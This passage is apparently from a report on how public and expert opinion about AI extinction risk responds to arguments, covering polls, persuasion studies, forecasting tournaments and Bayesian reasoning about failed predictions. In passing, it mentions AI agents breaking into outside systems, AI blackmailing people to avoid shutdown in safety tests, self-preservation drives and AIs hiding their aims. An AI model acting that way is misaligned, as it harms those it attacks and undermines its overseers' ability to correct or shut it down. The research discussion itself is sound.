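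American polls show no lasting increase in concern after the statement. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in YouGov's next poll (2023), taken in November, almost six months after the statement. By the end of 2024 it had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. The statement may have slowed the decline or worried people for a few weeks, but polls this far apart could not detect either effect.

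### Arguments and events

From July 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside computer systems. A poll that asked the same question about extinction shortly before July and again afterwards would help compare the effect of these events with that of arguments, but there seem to be no published results of this kind.

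The closest available evidence is a poll question about everyday life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% thought the opposite. The pollsters describe this as little changed since March. If the incidents had made people more pessimistic about AI in general, the answers should have changed. But someone could find the break-ins alarming and still expect AI to be useful at work, so the question may have missed the fears they caused.

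Other polls suggest that worry did grow. In September, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. But the incidents were not the only possible cause, because people were also hearing new arguments about catastrophe that month. Blaze Media's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning that AI could kill everyone, and that its chief executive called for slower development.

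There is also a longer trend to allow for, which differs by political group. On the question about the end of the human race, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). The incidents may not explain the rise among liberals, because Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar change in a June survey, before the disclosures. From 2023 to June, the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45% to 63%, while the share of conservative Republicans fell by 14 points.

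The total in Pew Research Center's survey was 52% in both years, so the two movements cancelled out. Both sides could read the same essays and watch the same news, so party politics seems a better explanation for this than the quality of anyone's argument.

Comparing polls that asked different questions would give a badly wrong picture of how opinion changed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters surveyed around the start of June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) appeared in mid-September. These figures don't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because the 63% combines 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Someone who gives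 extinction a 10% chance could truthfully have said in June that it was not likely and in September that the risk was moderate.

Two weeks later, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This also proves little about the effect of the incidents, because 55% of Americans were already worried about an existential threat from AI when asked a similar question in January 2023, according to a list of polls kept by AI Impacts.

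The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how about 1,300 Americans answered the same core questions in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second survey ended before most of the disclosures, so a third could still provide a proper before-and-after comparison.

Even after the news about agents, 52% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. This fits AI Impacts' survey, in which the arguments that raised p(doom) most were about human activities getting out of hand, such as people using AI to create catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species raised it less. Many readers apparently find it easier to imagine a dangerous person with a new weapon than a machine with its own aims, the threat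 at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

Believing in the danger also doesn't mean caring about it as a political issue. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of them thought extinction likely but left AI off the list. Some may think politicians can't do anything about it, and others may not have meant their answer about extinction very seriously. Either way, an argument that raised the 27% by a few points would not necessarily bring a campaign more votes.

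### Which of these studies tested length

Two of the five provide some evidence about length, but they point in different directions. Lyle Cantor, who wrote the shortest of the four essays in Alexander's experiment, said in the comments that it was about 20% as long as the others and only slightly less persuasive. If that's right, it suggests that a short argument can persuade nearly as well as a long one.

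However, the experiment could have missed a difference between essays nearly as large as the average effect, which was 0.5 points. Each essay had roughly 725 readers. If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 points between two essays. Cantor's essay also lost more of its effect over the following month than the others did, though Alexander attributed this to noise.

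The essay was also hard to read. One reader called it "long, wordy, and dry", although it was by far the shortest of the four. Others objected to its academic style, including a sentence about "von Neumann's mathematical theory of microeconomics". A short essay in plain English might have done better.

The Existential Risk Observatory found the opposite pattern when it combined its two rounds. The longer an article was, the more of its readers named AI as a possible cause of extinction for the first time or moved it up their list. The relationship was weaker for videos. But each article or video had only 50 participants, so a result such as 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points. There were also exceptions, such as a Washington Post article that did much worse than a Salon article of about the same length.

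The articles differed in length, but also in their writers, the points they made and how much people trusted the outlet. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News, and articles from the more trusted outlets usually had larger effects. If trusted outlets tend to publish longer articles, trust alone could explain the whole link between length and effect.

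Wilson's texts also varied in length, but only over a narrow range, and there was no pattern between length and how much they raised concern. The text that took people longest, just over four minutes including the questions, raised concern most, and the quickest, at about a minute and a half, came second. AI Impacts kept all its arguments short, and Kestin and Soares studied a single event, so their results can't show what a longer or shorter version would have done. None of the five studies tested the same argument at two different lengths.

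## How AI researchers and forecasters respond to long cases

Most people in those five studies could not check a technical argument about AI. Researchers who build AI systems can, and skilled forecasters are used to weighing unfamiliar evidence, so both groups should be well placed to judge a long case. Some have spent hours on one and others months, but their opinions moved less than one might expect, although some of the studies were too small to detect a modest change.

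### What AI researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave 28 researchers eight introductions to AI risk, which took about three and a half hours in all. They chose the researchers at random from people with papers at three leading conferences on machine learning (ML), the method behind modern AI. The researchers rated each introduction on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

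The table lists the introductions from most to least popular overall. Several are about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, posts on how AI changes as it grows | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gates, talk on what AI researchers think about the risk | 2nd | Joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Bowman, essay for researchers who work on language | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | 3rd |
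| Schulman, common arguments about alignment | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Russell, short essay on myths about AI | Joint 3rd | Joint 2nd | Joint 4th |
| Christiano, talk on alignment research | Joint 6th | Not reported | Joint 4th |
| Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | Joint 6th | Joint last | Joint 4th |
| Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8th | Joint last | 8th |

Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers prefer technical material by other ML researchers to philosophical material. Carlsmith's argument, which many people who worry about AI admire, came last. In their comments, the ML researchers asked for evidence from real systems and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

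The ranks make the differences look more certain than they are. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, a gap that chance would produce about three times in ten. Gates and Burns left the authors' names on the material, so fame within the field may have affected the ratings as much as technical style did. The ratings showed no obvious pattern by length. Gates's talk took longest, at 48 minutes, and came second, while Schulman's piece took about 15 minutes and came fourth.

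A bigger problem is that researchers can like a text without becoming more worried. One reader of Gates's post pointed out that Steinhardt's series spends little time on AI risk, and that an article on some other subject could have won. The argument about music in AI Impacts' survey almost did. The two introductions that argued most directly for existential risk, by Cotra and Carlsmith, were among the least popular. Gates's talk is a partial exception, since it discussed the risk at length and still did well, but the researchers knew that Gates was running the survey.

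### An interview and a five-minute reading

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two ML conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly divided on both. Common objections were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch it before anyone used the system.

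Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are encouraging for long conversations, but the researchers were reporting on themselves to the project that had interviewed them, and there was no control group. The answers also don't show the direction of the effect, since a researcher who became more certain that the danger was imaginary could have said yes.

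The transcripts contain some better evidence that people reconsidered. Thirty researchers said at some point that AI would never match humans in every area, and nine of them also gave a date by which it might. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the researchers gave the date after saying "never", so they may have changed their minds as they talked. Like the AI models that argued about politics, an interviewer can answer each person's own objections.

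In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested short readings on a similar audience. He emailed 1,090 people who worked or studied in AI and got 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. Their opinions fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and switch off, and one that sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that beats the best human scientists at research.

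| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

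Only about ten people in the sample were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. The camps also overlap more than their names suggest. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the danger is real but exaggerated in headlines.

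Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be perfect). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case a long explanation might reduce it. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Besides, 51% of respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them did not know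 the name for the idea.

Field tested whether an argument would change participants' minds by randomly giving each of them one of four short readings and then asking for their opinions again. Three were warnings: Russell's essay, an older one by Bill Joy about technology in general, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news story about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but by too little to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had much the same effect as the news story. When participants were asked what was wrong with their reading, one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

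Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts hold robust world views and resist changing them. His experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per reading. With groups that size, a comparison of final answers alone has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two readings only if they differ by about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.6 points on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, so an effect that large would mean a five-minute reading had moved academics more than halfway to the safety researchers' opinion. Comparing each person's answers before and after would help somewhat, but the experiment could still have missed an ordinary persuasive effect.

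### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far more time. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Later they worked in mixed teams, and finally they saw another team's reasoning.

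Astral Codex Ten explains that because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers mostly paid for other things, such as arguments that persuaded other participants and accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to a disaster. They also paid people for guessing what other participants would answer, which had worked in earlier experiments.

The median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

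| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other threat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others.

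This was a poor test of a long argument about AI, though, because participants had so much else to do. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, recalled that the tournament had 59 questions and that the organisers asked everyone to work on at least 15. He would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he found no way to get them to look more closely. His main success was with someone who thought it a mystery how an AI could understand causes. That person could imagine a solution after McCluskey pointed them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

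Another participant remembered that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then only written notes were left to work from. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many of those who stayed may have spent only a few hours arguing about AI over the four months.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure. In a separate survey of the public by the Institute, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the probability of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Institute thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to the wording. If it affected them even slightly, some of the gap between 3% and 0.38% could come from how people turn a vague feeling into a number.

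The results did change at least one outsider's estimate. Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to 20–25% when he saw how far he was from both groups. By Bayes' rule, this means he treated the forecasts as one and a half to two times as likely if humanity survives AI than if it doesn't. He might have lowered it further if he had not read McCluskey's account, because he found it easy to defer to the superforecasters until he heard their arguments, which he thought were bad.

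### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, writing and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

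| Median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by five points, almost entirely because the concerned group's estimates fell. Argument explains little of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring.

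The Institute counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or collapsed, for at least a million years, to under a million people or a tiny economy. A future in which AI rules over a large and comfortable human population would not count, so these figures are not directly comparable with a p(doom) that includes any permanent loss of human power.

Each group understood the other well enough to summarise its arguments, and they agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or widespread misery, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They differed widely over speed. The median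 concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

Participants also looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would change their view of the main dispute. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer could be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by about a twentieth.

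### Why a sceptic can rationally expect to move very little

A result that small sounds like proof of closed minds, but part of it follows from the rules of probability. If you knew that tomorrow's evidence would raise your estimate, you should raise it today. Your present probability for a claim H must therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might hold after looking for some evidence E, weighted by how likely you think each result is:

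P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

This is called the conservation of expected evidence. Take a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, the sceptic will go to 5%. The rule then fixes x, the sceptic's estimate if it does not appear:

1% = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × x

x = (1% − 0.5%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56%

A sceptic who would become more worried if the sign appeared by 2030 has to become less worried if it doesn't. Someone who would move to 5% after the sign but stay at 1% without it is inconsistent. If the sign has a 10% chance of appearing, those answers average 1.4%, which should already be their estimate. Likewise, if a dangerous act by an AI would raise believers' p(doom), years without one have to lower it.

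A consistent sceptic of this kind looks stubborn to others, because nine times out of ten they expect their estimate to fall by less than half a percentage point. Large increases must also be rare, or the average of their possible later estimates would exceed 1%. A sceptic who starts at 1% has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20%. For someone who starts at 0.1%, like the median sceptic in the collaboration, the chance is at most one in 200.

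The rule restricts the concerned group much less. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% could consistently think it up to 76% likely that they will one day put it at 1% or below, provided they would otherwise become almost certain of catastrophe. So if the concerned group barely responded to the sceptics' arguments, the rule doesn't explain why.

The average also depends on whose probabilities one uses. If a concerned forecaster thinks the warning sign is 80% likely, they will expect the sceptic's estimate in 2030 to average about 4.1%, four times what the sceptic expects. Both people can be consistent while each expects the other to move towards their view.

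The Institute gives an example in which different evidence matters to each side. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring development, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%, while its absence would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% sees a 20% chance of an alarming development, which would raise their estimate to 3.37%, while its absence would lower it to 0.41%. With the real cruxes, too, evidence that settled one side's doubts would often not have moved the other. The concerned mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, and the sceptics whether AI would help create lethal technology or visibly seek power.

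It is still irrational to dismiss a good argument. The rule is about what people should expect before they hear an argument, and one that surprises them can justify a large update in either direction. Small changes after eight weeks of debate are reasonable only if the participants heard little that surprised them.

### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasting questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate on those questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue.

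Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
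| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios comparing the two groups as forecasters of AI. The four results are not independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models were improving would spoil all four forecasts. A ratio of 3 or 4 in the experts' favour for the whole table is therefore more sensible than the roughly 65 to 1 produced by multiplying the ratios.

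That result still favors the experts, but they did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to progress fast.

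The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every kind of risk, so the result supports neither people who worry about AI nor sceptics. This is weak evidence, because only some of the questions were about AI and predicting "no change" did well on many of them.

The questions about AI progress also did not capture most of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Someone with that view can accept that AI is advancing much faster than expected and still think extinction very unlikely. The adversarial collaboration similarly found that progress on many ordinary AI abilities was not a strong crux.

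Forecasters have kept underestimating AI. In 2026 the Institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its newer panel was substantially underestimating progress. That April and May, it surveyed the panel about AGI, now defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

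In 2022 the two groups were further apart on a related question, when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The experts expected this in 2045 and the superforecasters in 2060. The comparison is rough, because different people answered in 2026 and the milestone was different, but it suggests that four years of visible progress brought the groups' dates closer together. Their estimates of extinction had not moved closer after months of argument.

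### Stubbornness, world views or old news

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour something close to stubbornness as the explanation for the tournament's stalemate. They write that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were ideal users of Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is safer when no one can check a forecast for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

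Both findings have more innocent explanations. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it exceeds human ability should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People may misjudge others because they commonly assume that others think as they do. Most estimates in the tournament were low, so this habit would make unworried participants seem more perceptive than worried ones, who would look biased. It may also partly explain the Institute's finding that participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk.

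A more charitable explanation is that people already knew the arguments and had taken them into account. This fits the 22 people in the collaboration, who could restate each other's cases, and the self-described experts at the Harvard event, none of whom became more worried. It fits the tournament poorly, because Alexander thought that many of its participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. They could still have taken that kind of argument into account. Several sceptics remembered earlier technologies that had changed the economy less than enthusiasts predicted, and someone with that experience may discount a new prediction before hearing its details.

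The second explanation overlaps here with a third, that the two sides have different views of how the world works. The collaboration provides the best evidence for this third explanation. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that when humans arrived, they often wiped out less clever species such as large mammals. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict anything.

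Sceptics' distrust of chains of reasoning matters more than the length of the argument. Explaining each step better will not persuade a reader who distrusts such reasoning, and with a one-sentence version they would have to trust the same steps without seeing them. The sceptics in the collaboration said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities in a real system would move them. The ML researchers who read Carlsmith and the others also asked for this kind of evidence. Experience of real systems is a limited guide, though, if the danger appears only in systems that nobody has built yet.

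World views seem to explain most of the deadlock in 2023, when people had time and understood each other. In 2022, haste and an overloaded list of questions probably contributed as much as world views did. But a world view that no argument can shift looks much like stubbornness, and one of the most informative questions for both groups in the collaboration was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views may be sensible, because a trusted colleague's change of mind is evidence that something new has come to light, or it may reflect a wish to agree with friends.

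The participants left a way to tell these apart by recording in advance how various events before 2030 would change their estimates. The break-ins by AI agents that companies disclosed from July 2026 resemble the demonstrations the sceptics asked for, though they may not meet the exact terms of any question. A stubborn sceptic would find a reason why the promised update no longer applied, and so would a stubborn believer if the dangerous abilities failed to appear.

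## How believers absorb evidence against their view

People can have good reason to keep a belief after a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, astronomers kept the theory and were right to, because an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. People can avoid or discount evidence at several stages: when they choose what to look at, when they decide how hard to test it, when they decide what to blame for a failed prediction, and when they later describe what happened. Most research on these stages concerns subjects far from AI, such as the death penalty, flying saucers and people's opinions of their own looks.

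### What people look for

People tend to test an idea by looking for cases that would fit it. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes why this can work, even though it sounds like a way to deceive yourself. If the thing the idea predicts would otherwise be rare, you learn a lot by finding it, and also by looking hard and not finding it. A researcher who suspects that AI systems will blackmail people who try to switch them off is therefore right to build tests in which a system could do so. The method goes wrong if the researcher reports the blackmail and ignores the tests in which none occurred.

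Avoiding evidence is harder to defend. In an experiment by Eil and Rao that Gershman describes, people guessed their rank among the participants in intelligence and attractiveness, then learned how they compared with one other randomly chosen person. Those who thought they were near the bottom would pay not to learn their true rank. More information should on average improve an estimate, so people who pay to avoid it must care about something besides accuracy. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI or selling it has a similar motive to avoid reading the other side's best paper.

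### How hard they test it

Eil and Rao's participants also treated good and bad news differently. They changed their estimates about as much as Bayes' rule requires when the comparison flattered them, but too little when it didn't. The obvious explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. Gershman suggests another explanation, that people who start with a high opinion of themselves may reasonably suspect that a bad result was a fluke or that the judge was unusually harsh.

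He and three colleagues tested this idea with a game about two gold mines, each with a fixed chance of producing gold instead of rocks. Some players knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly filled the mine with gold, so they had a reason to discount gold. Others knew that a bandit sometimes filled it with rocks, so they had a reason to discount rocks. Players did learn more from rocks in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, as they should. But they also learned more from good outcomes overall, so wishful thinking may have played a part too.

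Biased assimilation is the habit of readily accepting evidence for one's own view and looking for flaws in evidence against it. In the classic 1979 study, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards, both groups held their original views on deterrence more strongly.

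The overall change is weaker evidence of irrationality than many social psychologists thought, because everyone read both studies. Suppose a supporter moves up three points after reading the study that favors their view and down one after reading the study that opposes it. They end up two points more convinced, although each study moved them in the direction it should have. They gave the two studies unequal weight, but this is milder than the backfire effect, in which a correction makes people believe the corrected claim more strongly.

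Even when evidence against a belief actually strengthens it, the change can be consistent with Bayes' rule. In 2014 Jern and colleagues showed that people could respond as Lord's participants did if they believed that researchers distort their findings. A supporter of the death penalty might treat a study against it mainly as further evidence of distortion.

The same could happen with an alarming safety test of an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three readers each give AI catastrophe 10%. They agree that an honest laboratory would report an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, and that a biased laboratory would always report one. They disagree only about how common bias is:

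| Reader | Chance of bias if the danger is real | Chance of bias if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of the alarming result | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% | 20% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Distrustful | 80% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Suspects a racket | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 8% |

A reader with ordinary distrust moves in the same direction as a trusting reader, but by only one point. To move the other way, a reader has to believe that exaggeration is much more common when there is nothing to find. If the report were a reassuring one from an AI company instead of an alarming one, the last row would describe a believer who sees every reassurance as a sign of a cover-up.

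Gershman concludes that persuading people often means changing the assumptions they use to interpret evidence. If a reader suspects that a laboratory publishes alarming reports for its own gain, another such report would do little to persuade them, but learning that the laboratory also regularly publishes reassuring results might do more.

### What people blame when a prediction fails

People nearly always need a side assumption, or auxiliary hypothesis, to get a testable prediction from a general belief. The belief that superhuman AI would kill everyone yields no prediction about next year until someone adds assumptions about how capable AI will be by then and whether it would act openly. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* explains that if a theory and its side assumptions are all true, the prediction will come true, so a failed prediction means that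 the theory or at least one assumption is false. Logic alone can't show which.

Probability can divide the blame. Take someone who holds a theory of AI catastrophe at 90% and gives 30% to an independent assumption, that the danger will cause visible harm by a certain date. If both are true, there is certain to be visible harm by then. Before the date, this person's beliefs look like this:

| | Assumption true | Assumption false |
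|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 27% | 63% |
| Theory false | 3% | 7% |

The date passes and no harm appears, which rules out the 27%. The other three possibilities add up to 73%, and each keeps its share of that total:

theory: 63 ÷ 73 ≈ 86%

assumption: 3 ÷ 73 ≈ 4%

The person's confidence in the theory has barely fallen, while their confidence in the assumption has fallen sharply. If they had given the assumption 90%, the four possibilities would have been 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Ruling out the 81% leaves 19%, and the probability of the theory falls to 9 ÷ 19, or 47%.

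Gershman takes the general formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who published it in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). If T is the probability of the theory and A the probability of the assumption given the theory, then:

T afterwards = T × (1 − A) / (1 − T × A)

A failed prediction should therefore always lower a person's confidence in the theory, unless they were completely certain of the theory or gave the assumption no chance. The drop should be largest when they were confident of the assumption. A person who says "I was never sure about the date" can fairly keep most of their belief, but only if they really were unsure beforehand.

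Under the formula, a quiet period is certain whenever the theory or the assumption is false. Criminals might still use AI to cause visible harm, but the answer stays the same if this is equally likely whether the theory, the assumption or both are false. The answer changes for someone who thinks a dangerous AI would either do visible harm or hide its aims and behave perfectly, while a clumsy AI that isn't dangerous would have an even chance of doing some visible damage. A quiet period then raises their confidence in the theory from 90% to 93%, which is consistent as long as visible damage would lower it to 84%.

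Gershman argues that people have two habits that would make them behave as the formula describes. They expect only a few explanations to be plausible, and they expect causes to produce their effects reliably. When a cause works only some of the time, for example, four-year-olds tend to assume that something hidden is blocking it. But Gershman says it is unresolved whether people really are rational in this way, and he accepts that motivated reasoning could explain much of the same behaviour.

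### Sound excuses and evasions

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to explain an irregular orbit. In 1845, he and John Couch Adams independently calculated that one would explain the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune a year later. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the oddity without it. Both proposals were reasonable at first because each gave other people a new object to look for. The second became an evasion only for those who kept believing in Vulcan after better observations and a better theory were available.

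Some excuses can be tested without waiting for a new prediction. In the 1920s Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off particles under radioactive bombardment. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Rutherford's didn't. The natural excuse for Rutherford's side was that Pettersson's assistants were unreliable. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested this and found that they reported as many flashes when there could be no particles. People who dismiss an AI safety test as badly designed could check this by running a better one.

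A theory's record also affects how reasonable it is to explain away a failed prediction. *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect* reports a psychology experiment in which four of five predictions succeeded. It attributes the failure to a faulty side assumption because the underlying theories had done well before. It accepts that the theories should be blamed instead if later research supports the assumption, or if they also fail when combined with other assumptions. Theories about superhuman AI have no such record, so their supporters have less justification for blaming a side assumption when a prediction fails. Sceptics who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies do have a record to cite, but it covers only technologies that were less intelligent than the people who made them.

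Repeated excuses should add up. *When Rituals Fail* applies Gershman's account to rainmakers who explain a dry spell by saying that somebody broke a taboo or that the ritual was not pure enough. A single failure might deserve that explanation. But suppose the holder of the catastrophe theory gives a new date each time the old one passes, again with a 30% chance of visible harm if the theory is true. Each quiet period multiplies the odds of the theory by 0.7:

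| Dates that have passed quietly | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 10 | 20% |

No single failed prediction lowers the theory's probability by more than about nine percentage points, but after seven failures the theory is more likely false than true. A believer who returns to 90% confidence before each new date is evading the evidence, even if every excuse sounds fair. This is harder to do if the believer has said in advance what would count against the theory. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* argues that scientists who believe the brain works by Bayes' rule should commit to such terms in advance. It says that they adjust their assumptions whenever the data don't fit, and that a theory that can explain any result after the event has no predictive power.

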